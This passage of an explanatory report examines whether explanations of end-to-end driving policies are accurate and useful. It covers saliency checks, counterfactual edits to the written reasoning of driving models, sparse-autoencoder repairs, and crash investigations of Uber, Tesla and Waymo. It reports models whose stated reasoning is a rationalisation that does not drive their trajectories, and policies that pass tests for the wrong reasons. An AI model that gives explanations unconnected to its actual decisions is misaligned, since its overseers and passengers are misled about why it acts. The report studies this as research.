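|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim (used for training) | 19% | 76% |
| Odyssey | 11% | 56% |
| HUGSIM | 3% | 47% |

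On AlpaSim, the recordings alone raised the pass rate to 51%. Leaving out the corrections for situations the policy had reached by itself lowered the final figures by 9 to 15 percentage points. Nobody had explained the policy's decisions, yet it improved in two simulators where it had never trained, which suggests that it learned something general about turning.

A more targeted fix worked less well. Small heading errors seemed to cause many of the failures, so Gao and colleagues pushed the car off course at turns and trained the policy to steer back. The policy then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without the new data. But it completed no more ordinary turns than that policy on any of the three benchmarks, even though the researchers had accurately described what went wrong on the road.

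More varied training can also prevent goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

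Engineers still have to vary the right thing. The standard CoinRun levels already differ in layout, obstacles and enemies, and none of that variety taught the agent to look for the coin. Rewards have the same limitation. Many current methods sample a group of trajectories for one scene and reinforce those that score above average, using an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

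When the van's hazard lights are on, all the trajectories may stop safely and score 0.9. Every advantage is then zero, so training does not correct the policy's reliance on the lights. If the lights are off, and two of four trajectories stop while the other two hit the van and score 0, the advantages are 1 for stopping and −1 for hitting the van, and the policy learns to stop. If all four hit the van, the advantages are zero again. Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning cannot improve behaviour that the policy never tries. For this reason, some methods they describe add recovery examples or deliberately sample different manoeuvres.

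### What tests cannot cover

A closed-loop test can expose a wrongly learned rule only in a scene where that rule and the intended one lead to different driving. Testers have to think of such a scene or include one by chance. Twenty features of a street that can each be present or absent, such as hazard lights, rain or a cyclist, make more than a million combinations, before counting distances and speeds. Recorded scenes do not cover these combinations evenly. If vans in the training recordings nearly always have their hazard lights on, vans in the test recordings probably do too.

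Test driving reduces the risk, but it takes a lot of it. Knox and colleagues' comparison implies that sober American teenagers drive around 75,000 km per collision. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, a company would need to drive it about 225,000 km without a collision. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of roads, weather and traffic in the test.

A policy can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In a replication of the coin experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent did not seek out the coin and ran past it if it was not on the way. It still got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin's position was random, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. No one could have learned this from the score alone. Models with the same overall score can also behave differently. Two of the models that Gao and colleagues tested both scored 0.46 overall on HUGSIM,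 but one completed 51% of the turns and the other 68%.

Developers can fit their policies to closed-loop tests as well. Gao and colleagues compared results for the five models whose developers had trained them or reported results on one of three benchmarks. They found that these models completed 64% of the turns on this "home" benchmark and 36% on the other two. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) explains why a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator fails when engineers install it directly in a real vehicle. The real sensors give the policy less complete information than the simulator does, and the same command moves the car differently because its wheelbase, steering, delays and tyre grip differ.

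Explanations could help engineers decide which scenes to test. When Langosco and colleagues mapped what influenced the CoinRun agent's value estimate, the map highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin. An engineer who saw that map would have a reason to test the agent with the coin moved away from the wall. Scores from the original levels could not have given her that reason.

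## Are explanations of driving policies accurate, and do they improve driving?

A map like the one from CoinRun helps an engineer only if it shows what influenced the network. If it doesn't, she may test the wrong thing or decide there is nothing to test. Researchers check explanations by changing something, such as the network's weights, input or written reasons, and seeing whether the explanation and the driving change as they should.

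### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, and redrew the saliency maps. This removes what the network learned, so the maps should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method known for its sharp pictures, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training.

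An edge detector would outline a double-parked van without using the policy, so an engineer might mistake a similar outline in a saliency map for evidence that the policy was responding to the van. Integrated Gradients carries some of the same risk because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank baseline. Bright shapes can therefore appear in the map even when the gradients mean little.

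Passing this check shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. An engineer has to mask or move a highlighted region to learn whether it affects the driving, as Nvidia's engineers did with PilotNet.

### Does the written reasoning determine the trajectory?

Many vision-language-action models write out reasons before they produce a trajectory, for example "Stop for the van blocking the lane". In the system that Kim and colleagues built in 2018, a separate network wrote the sentence after the driving network had acted. In the newer models the text comes first, and it becomes part of the input for the trajectory. If o is what the car observes, c the reasoning text and τ the trajectory, the model computes

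$$\pi(c, \tau \mid o) = \pi(c \mid o)\;\pi(\tau \mid c, o)$$

Because the last factor depends on o as well as c, the network can compute its trajectory from the images, the car's speed and the route without using the text it has just generated. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that such text may be a coherent rationalisation with no causal link to the decision.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training the same kind of model with different information missing. They built about 50,000 training examples from nuPlan recordings and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning for each. GPT-4.1 was given the path the human driver went on to take, so its reasons are rationalisations, like those in BDD-X.

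| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, and the car's speed, past path and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| The same without reasoning or images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model that wrote no reasons and a model with no view of the road both drove as well as the model that wrote reasons. When the researchers replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell by only 0.2. They also mirrored the car's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote a correct argument for the original manoeuvre and then planned the opposite one.

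These results reflect the test as much as the models. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it is already doing, and a score that a planner without visual input can match cannot show whether another planner uses its visual input or its stated reasoning. The mirrored paths are better evidence because the trajectory there did not match the text.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four released models without retraining them. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the edited version. Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

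$$\Delta = d(\tau_{\text{edited}},\, \tau_{\text{original}}) - d(\tau_{\text{paraphrased}},\, \tau_{\text{original}})$$

Here d is the average distance between two trajectories. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. All figures below are in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
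|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to removing the text than to changing its meaning, and AutoVLA showed the same pattern on a second dataset. ORION's planner receives an internal signal from the language model instead of the words, so edits to the words can affect it only indirectly. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, all three changes of meaning moved the trajectory. Rewriting the decision moved it by 0.64 metres on average and by about 2 metres at its far end.

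The two Alpamayo models come from Nvidia and share an architecture. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 version they tested had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the text matter more, although one pair of models is not enough to establish this.

A small effect from changing the explanation isn't necessarily a fault. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", a good policy should still stop, because the pedestrian is still in the camera images. Blanking the cameras is also a far more drastic change than altering one sentence. But the experiment does rule out treating the sentence as an account of what produced the trajectory, at least for AutoVLA and ORION.

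A passenger would also want the explanation to change when the scene does. Manalu and colleagues removed the object given as the reason in each model's explanation, using an image editor that also erases shadows and reflections. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the object, but sometimes they described a new manoeuvre while the trajectory stayed nearly the same. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, but its trajectory hardly changed.

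### Knowing the causes and acting on them

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models which things in a scene matter. In their example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and another car parked on the shoulder. The car proceeds because the light is green. The pedestrian has no effect yet but would if she stepped out, and the parked car has no effect. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about such differences.

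Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated (−0.1) with accuracy in predicting the human driver's path. UniDrive-VLA predicted the path most accurately but came seventh on the questions. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a particular model uses the information in its answers when it predicts a path. Answers that a program could not parse also counted as wrong, which lowers the scores of models that follow instructions badly.

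A second part of the benchmark tested the question more directly by telling the models to plan for a changed premise, such as the light having been red. ORION kept essentially the same trajectory in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its trajectory suitably in about half. Few driving models train on hypothetical instructions like these, so some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar task.

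Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with text prescribing contradictory manoeuvres, and the model's trajectory did not change. They did this in a single scene to show that it can happen. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect on average over 349 driving events, which is better evidence of how the model usually behaves.

### Rewarding agreement between reasons and actions

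*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia model trained to make its written reasoning match its driving. The model writes a sentence linking what it observes to a decision, then generates a six-second trajectory from the sentence and the scene. After supervised training, a reinforcement learning stage rewards the quality of the trajectory, the quality of the reasoning as graded by a large reasoning model, and agreement between the reasoning and the action. Beside the double-parked van, a model that wrote "Stop for the van blocking the lane" would earn the agreement reward if its planned trajectory stopped, but not if it pulled out. The paper reports that this stage raised agreement by 37% and graded reasoning quality by 45%.

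An explanation that contradicts the car's movement is useless, so the two should agree. But agreement does not prove that the text caused the movement, because a model can get the reward in several ways. The text may influence the trajectory, the network may compute the trajectory from the images and then generate matching text, or both may follow from the route instruction. In the last case, the instruction "turn right" separately produces a sentence about turning right and a right turn.

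When AutoVLA's text stated a direction, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). Yet replacing its decision with one from another scene moved the trajectory by about a centimetre on average, so an evaluator who measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that AutoVLA's reasons were reliable.

The Alpamayo models had the opposite problem. Alpamayo-1.5's text influenced its trajectory more than AutoVLA's did, but the trajectory ended on the side given in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly fewer than expected by chance. For Alpamayo-R1, the count was 59 of 121. These counts may understate the agreement, because many of the models' sentences describe a small nudge around an obstacle. A car can nudge left and then return to its lane, and a bend in the road can shift the endpoint to either side.

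Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the distinction a precise form. Let do(c = c′) mean that someone overwrites the model's reasoning with c′ and changes nothing else. In the strictest version of their definition, the reasoning is faithful only if the scene affects the trajectory through the text alone:

$$p\big(\tau \mid \text{do}(c = c'),\, o\big) = p(\tau \mid c')$$

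If a model's explanation determines its action, the two will agree, but they can also agree perfectly when the explanation has no effect on the action. An engineer has to overwrite the explanation to tell these cases apart. If the car stops behind a van no matter what action the new text describes, the original explanation did not make it stop.

No car could drive safely if the text alone determined its actions, because a sentence such as "pass the van on the left" leaves out the position of the kerb. A more realistic requirement is that the text determine the choice of manoeuvre and the images determine the exact path. A passenger could then rely on the text to learn why the car passed, but not why it left 80 centimetres of room.

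Foutter and colleagues also examined how reinforcement learning changed an Alpamayo model. An annotator compared the model's reasoning before and after this training on 200 examples. The trajectories often improved where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse, so better driving was not a sign of better reasoning.

They then trained their own planner with a stricter reward. A critic called Pinocchio checks five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the trajectory carries out the decision. If c(u, v) is the critic's estimated probability that step v is consistent with step u, and τ* is the human's path, the main part of the reward is

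$$R = -\text{ADE}(\tau, \tau^{*}) + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{uv}\, \log c(u, v)$$

ADE is the average distance from the human's path, and λ sets the weight of each link. The penalty for a link is zero if the critic assigns it a probability of 100%, about 0.7 at 50%, and 2.3 at 10%.

| Training | Average distance from human path | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
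| Then rewarded for the path alone | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Then rewarded for the path and for consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Consistent reasoning made the planned paths about 4% less accurate. Foutter and colleagues argue that the benefit appears in rare situations. They tested this by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their planner responded appropriately in both words and movement in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the planner rewarded for the path alone. They used the same language model, Gemini, to draw the hazards, label the critic's training data and grade the results. The experiment does not establish whether consistent reasoning makes a car safer.

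Rewarding agreement may also make models worse at answering causal questions. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general-purpose models their developers had started from. Driving-specific training lowered accuracy on the causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points, with the largest loss in Alpamayo-1.5. Losses were largest where rewards tied the reasoning to ordinary recorded trajectories. Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences to reward design, but four pairs of models are too few to be sure of the cause.

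### Can reasoning help without explaining?

Writing out reasons might make a model drive better, even if the reasons do not describe how it decides. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves driving, whether or not it is faithful.

The evidence on whether written reasoning improves driving is mixed. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that outputs only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Song and colleagues found no benefit, but most situations in the test may have been too easy for reasoning to matter. According to *LaST-VLA* (2026), AutoVLA and one other project found that written reasoning can make planning worse in some scenarios.

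AutoVLA's response to deleted text is consistent with the idea that reasoning text can help a model drive without explaining its decisions. Its trajectory depended much more on having some text in the usual place than on what the text meant. The network may use the extra steps of computation, or it may never have learned to drive without them. In either case, a regulator would learn little about the decision from reading the text.

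### Looking inside a planner

Examining a network's internal activity is the most direct way to find out what it uses. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard did this with the GTRS planner, then changed what they found and measured the effect on driving scores. Their work is the strongest evidence so far that explaining a driving policy can lead to a repair.

GTRS evaluates many candidate trajectories, with a separate output for each part of the driving score, such as collisions, progress and traffic lights. Just before those outputs, the network summarises each candidate and its surroundings as a list of numbers, x. Each number usually depends on several unrelated things, such as a van, a bend and wet tarmac, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little.

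A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list in terms of features that are easier to interpret. An encoder E turns x into a list of features z, nearly always with many zeros, and a dictionary D turns the features back into an approximation of x:

$$z = E(x), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz, \qquad \min_{E,\,D}\ \lVert x - D\,E(x)\rVert^2$$

The encoder keeps only the k largest features for each candidate. This limit forces it to describe each situation with a few recurring patterns, and in the best case each pattern corresponds to something a person can name. Motzkus and Bernhard chose a version with 256 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. They rejected larger versions partly because these spread information about the car's own speed and direction over many features and were more likely to memorise particular scenes. The driving network's weights stay fixed throughout.

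People still have to work out what each feature means. The researchers looked at the scenes that activated it most, grouped features that tended to be active together, and mapped each feature back onto the camera image. They found groups for junctions, for following traffic and for straight roads. Several features responded to a car in front, depending on its distance, type or colour. The researchers warn that some features may have no clear meaning, and that the image maps can be misleading when a feature represents something like lighting or the car's own speed.

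The same approach gave a surprising result in a second planner, iPad. Removing the image from its rear-facing camera changed no feature, so the planner had apparently never learned to use that camera. The finding is accurate and useful, though an engineer could also have made it by covering the camera and comparing the trajectories.

### The "car ahead" feature and the traffic-light score

To connect features to outputs, Motzkus and Bernhard first estimated each feature's influence from gradients. For output h and feature i, the estimate for one candidate is

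$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h(z)}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar z_i)$$

where f_h is the output and z̄ᵢ is the feature's average value. Gradients can mislead when a network responds unevenly, so they checked the strongest candidates directly. They set each feature to its average and measured how much the output changed:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,f_h(z) - f_h\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar z_i)}\big)\big|$$

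For example, if setting the feature to its average lowered the traffic-light output from 0.98 to 0.95, the feature's influence in that scene would be 0.03. Unlike a saliency map, this score measures the effect of intervening on the feature.

Feature 58 is active when a car is close ahead, and it influenced the output that predicts whether a trajectory obeys traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the planner had learned a correlation. Cars often stop close in front of you at traffic lights, so a car ahead is a clue that there may be a light, but it doesn't affect whether running the light is legal. A planner that relied on this clue might misjudge a red light on an empty road. Supporters of explanation have this kind of fault in mind when they say that two policies can get the same score for different reasons.

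It is unclear how much the fault matters. The researchers kept a connection if its influence exceeded a set fraction of the strongest influence on the same output, so a connection could be kept even if every influence on that output was tiny. They also calculated the influences from the ten scenes that activated each feature most, which probably overstates the feature's usual effect. The planner's trajectories already obeyed traffic lights almost perfectly, with a score of 0.9987. The finding is a good reason to test the planner at red lights with no car ahead, but Motzkus and Bernhard do not report such a test.

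### Switching off three features

For the repair, they set three other features (177, 59 and 71) to zero in every scene, then scored the trajectories that the altered planner selected.

| Measure (0 to 1) | With the autoencoder inserted | With three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| PDMS | 0.605 | 0.690 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
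| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the legal direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The original planner, without an autoencoder, had an EPDMS of 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score slightly because x̂ only approximates x. The gain is 0.096 over the planner with the autoencoder, but 0.069 over the original planner, which is the one a company would actually have. That is still a large improvement for a change that didn't require retraining the planner.

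But some of the improvement may have little to do with those three features. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a dozen autoencoders for GTRS, and one with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with no features switched off, so replacing the network's internal numbers with the autoencoder's close copy was enough to beat the original. Other autoencoders that copied the numbers almost as closely scored as low as 0.418, so the score is very sensitive to small disturbances at this point in the network. A useful control, which they do not report, would be to switch off many random sets of three features and see how often the score rises by as much.

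They selected feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several of the planner's outputs, which they took as a sign of harmful behaviour, and the other two features because both were influential and closely correlated with it. They do not say which scenes they used for this selection. If they used the evaluation scenes, the gain would partly come from fitting the selection to those scenes, and it could shrink on new ones.

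### How much did understanding contribute?

The "car ahead" feature, the easiest to understand in the paper, was not among the three that Motzkus and Bernhard report switching off for the repair, and they give no human-readable meaning for those three. The traffic-light score rose by only 0.0002. A program could have ranked all 256 features by their influence on the outputs, tried removing the top few and kept whatever raised the score, without anyone knowing what the features represented.

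Feature 177's influence on the predicted scores was not enough to show that it was a fault. A feature that lowers a trajectory's predicted scores might be harmful, or it might be detecting danger correctly, in which case removing it would make the car less safe. Working out what the feature responded to could have distinguished the two, but the paper's evidence is instead that the driving score rose after the feature was removed.

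That evidence depends on a hand-designed objective. Switching off the features made the car safer and slower, and whether this is an improvement depends on how much progress people would give up for safety. The EPDMS formula sets that trade-off. Progress has 5 of the 16 points in the weighted part of the score, so its fall of 0.1 alone lowers that part by only about 0.03. Staying on the road, avoiding collisions and driving in the legal direction are among the four terms that multiply the weighted part. The product of the four terms' average scores rose from about 0.61 to 0.82, which accounts for most of the gain.

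Most passengers would probably accept this trade, since the original planner left the drivable area so often. But the score generally rewards caution, and a stationary car can score up to 0.69, which is higher than the repaired planner's average. If three more features slowed the car further, the score might keep rising even after passengers no longer liked the result. Using explanations to repair a policy requires a sound objective as much as retraining it does.

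The method could still help people scrutinise an objective. Because the planner predicts each part of the score separately, an engineer can find out which features affect the collision prediction and which affect the progress prediction. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that this is harder for outputs such as traffic-light compliance, which are high when there is no violation. If a scene has no traffic light, the output is at its maximum, and no feature in the scene accounts for it. They suggest training future planners to detect violations directly.

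### Repair compared with retraining

Motzkus and Bernhard object that retraining is expensive and relies mainly on best guesses about what went wrong, but they do not compare their repair with retraining. A fair test could compare it with one of the reward-based methods that Yang and colleagues survey, by applying each to the same planner with the same scenes and a similar budget, then testing both results on scenes that neither method has used.

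Published scores cannot substitute for that experiment. DriveDPO's training raised PDMS from 82.5 to 90.0 out of 100, and switching off three features in GTRS raised it from 60.5 to 69.0. The second gain is larger, but the starting scores differ so much that the two were probably tested on different scenes, and a point gained on easy scenes is not equivalent to one gained on hard scenes. EPDMS scores are also unsafe to combine, because published results use different versions of its filter and only some include the harder displaced views. A ranking that mixed these results would mostly reflect how hard each test was.

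Gao and colleagues' work on failed turns comes closest to a controlled comparison. Training aimed at heading errors did no better on ordinary turns than equally long training that didn't target them. They diagnosed the fault by watching and disturbing the car, not by reading its features, but their result shows that correctly diagnosing a fault does not guarantee a better repair than more training.

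Engineers can switch off a feature in minutes and switch it back on just as quickly, even if they no longer have the planner's training data. This could serve as a temporary fix while they prepare a new version. The altered planner would still need new safety tests, as a retrained one would.

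## What passengers, investigators and regulators need to know

An engineer can check an explanation by switching off a feature in the network or editing an input image. A passenger has only a few seconds and no tools, a crash investigator works months later from what the car recorded, and a regulator has to make decisions about cars that have not crashed. These three groups need different information, and much of it has little to do with how the network works internally.

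### Passengers and safety drivers

In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, a voice told some of them what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some both. People who heard only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked their messages more. Those who heard both drove most safely but liked their messages less.

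In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people took simulated rides in an automated car. They trusted the car more when it explained an action beforehand rather than afterwards, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

Both studies are small, and in both the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the reasons were correct. They show what a good explanation can do for a driver or passenger, but not whether a learned policy can supply one. The sentences AutoVLA generates barely affect its trajectory, yet sentences like them might raise trust just as much. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and the most useful reading in CW-Net's road trial made the safety driver trust the planner less.

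### What the Tempe logs explained

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes to find their causes, without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did almost second by second.

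This was possible because the car used separate modules, not an end-to-end policy, and logged their results.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
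| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown | Switched between the two | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

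The sensors detected the woman in time, but two design rules made that detection almost useless. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so someone walking steadily across the road kept appearing stationary. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for them.

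Uber later changed both rules and how the car handled emergencies, then replayed the crash in simulation. The new software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which would have prevented the crash. Uber ran the simulation itself, and because it had changed several things at once, the result does not show how much each change contributed.

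An end-to-end policy's log would probably have lacked the two middle columns. Investigators could still have replayed the recording with the bicycle removed, or with the woman on a crosswalk, and compared the trajectories. That might have led them to the same two faults, but they would have had to guess which details of the scene to change.

### The decision to delay braking

The last two rows of the table reflect a choice about priorities. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to act. If the allowed braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard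 just to reduce the speed of impact.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how these limits affected the crash. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the woman. It hit her at 39 mph.

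| Braking from the moment the car recognised the emergency | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No one-second delay, but both of Uber's limits still in place | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, with deceleration changing at up to 20 m/s³ | Just over 20 mph |
| An immediate 0.92 g, the average that police calculated for that road | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the result in the last row is slightly too favourable. But the limit on jerk, which is how quickly the car's deceleration could change, apparently mattered more than the delay. Driving objectives often penalise jerk too, to keep passengers comfortable. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing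 at no more than 25 mph.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action could be reasonable in an experimental system that makes errors. But it objected that Uber had also ruled out hard braking in collisions the car could not avoid, and had switched off Volvo's factory emergency braking without fully replacing it. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

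People who favour working on the objective can point to this part of the investigation, because everyone involved could find out why the car hadn't braked, and the remaining question was how many needless emergency stops are acceptable to prevent one death. People who favour explanation can reply that outsiders learned of this trade-off only because investigators could see the rule. A bystander can't tell whether a car failed to brake because of a rule or because it didn't detect the person.

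Most of the causes the NTSB listed were outside the software. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had been streaming a video for the entire trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and did too little to supervise the remaining operator.

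An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or reduce its severity. The car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for an alert or an explanation to help. An earlier warning that the car could not identify something near its path might have made the operator look up. But a car that can't classify objects reliably would give such warnings constantly, and operators would learn to ignore them.

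### Poor visibility and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla has described its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), as an end-to-end neural network since version 12, which reached most customers in 2024. The driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which handles vehicle defects and recalls, opened an investigation into four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was on. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine such crashes, including one in which a pedestrian died, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency then moved the case, which covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, to a more detailed engineering analysis.

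The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 was widely available, so not all nine crashes are evidence about an end-to-end policy. FSD relies only on cameras, and the alleged defect is in a separate function that is supposed to detect when they can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

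Tesla began developing an update to this function in June 2024. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. This analysis is a counterfactual explanation, like those researchers produce by editing images, and investigators can use it without understanding the network's weights. But it was produced by Tesla, the company under investigation, and covers only the change Tesla chose to make.

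NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, lists in detail what investigators want. For each crash, they ask for:

- the software version and the updates installed
- logs, video and the car's speed at impact
- a recreation of what the driver's screen would have shown
- drawings of the path the system planned, with the relevant road users
- the number and type of visibility alerts, and the time between the last one and the crash.

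They also ask how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to detect poor visibility, and which conditions it cannot detect at all. The agency also asks about Tesla's reasoning. It wants the internal messages and test records behind a document titled "Radar Saves Us", and Tesla's definition of "regressions", a term its engineers use when measuring performance.

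Most of these requests concern what the car did, what it could detect, what it told the driver and what the company knew. None is for a saliency map or a list of the network's features. The drawings of the planned path come closest to an explanation of the policy, and any planner that outputs a trajectory can supply them. Investigators might ask for more if they had reliable tools for interpreting a network, but the letter shows how much they expect to learn without them.

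### A wrong answer from a person

A school-bus case in Austin, Texas, shows how an investigator who looked only at the driving policy could miss the cause of a failure. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its signals on. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed such buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

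NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on another Waymo car that passed a school bus, on 12 January 2026. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

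A perfectly faithful explanation of the car's second decision would have been "remote assistance reported no active signals". Investigators would still need to examine the car's software to learn why it had to ask, and the assistant's training, video quality or workload to learn why the answer was wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

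### When the law expects an explanation

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reviews existing legal rules for when one person owes another an explanation. It finds that society usually expects one when a decision affected someone other than the person who made it, knowing whether the decision was a mistake would be useful, and there is reason to suspect that it was.

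Suspicion can arise from the inputs, the outcome or the setting. For example, a self-driving car suddenly veering off an empty road is a suspicious outcome, since a single observation is enough to suggest that something went wrong. A company that gains from decisions that harm others also gives grounds for suspicion, even if each decision looks normal.

By this standard, a car's decision to wait 20 seconds behind a double-parked van needs no explanation, but a decision to pull out that forces a cyclist to brake probably does. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want explanations only for some decisions, because producing them takes effort that could do more good elsewhere. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. For now, the researchers recommend holding AI systems to about the same standard of explanation as people, which they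 expected to be technically feasible in general but sometimes burdensome.

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for an injury even if no one proves carelessness or bad intent. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of US product liability, where an injured person can recover damages for a poor design without showing how the manufacturer came to choose it. This supports the view that cars should be judged by results. But the injured person usually still has to show that the design was defective, and for a learned policy that may require evidence that the policy would behave the same way again.

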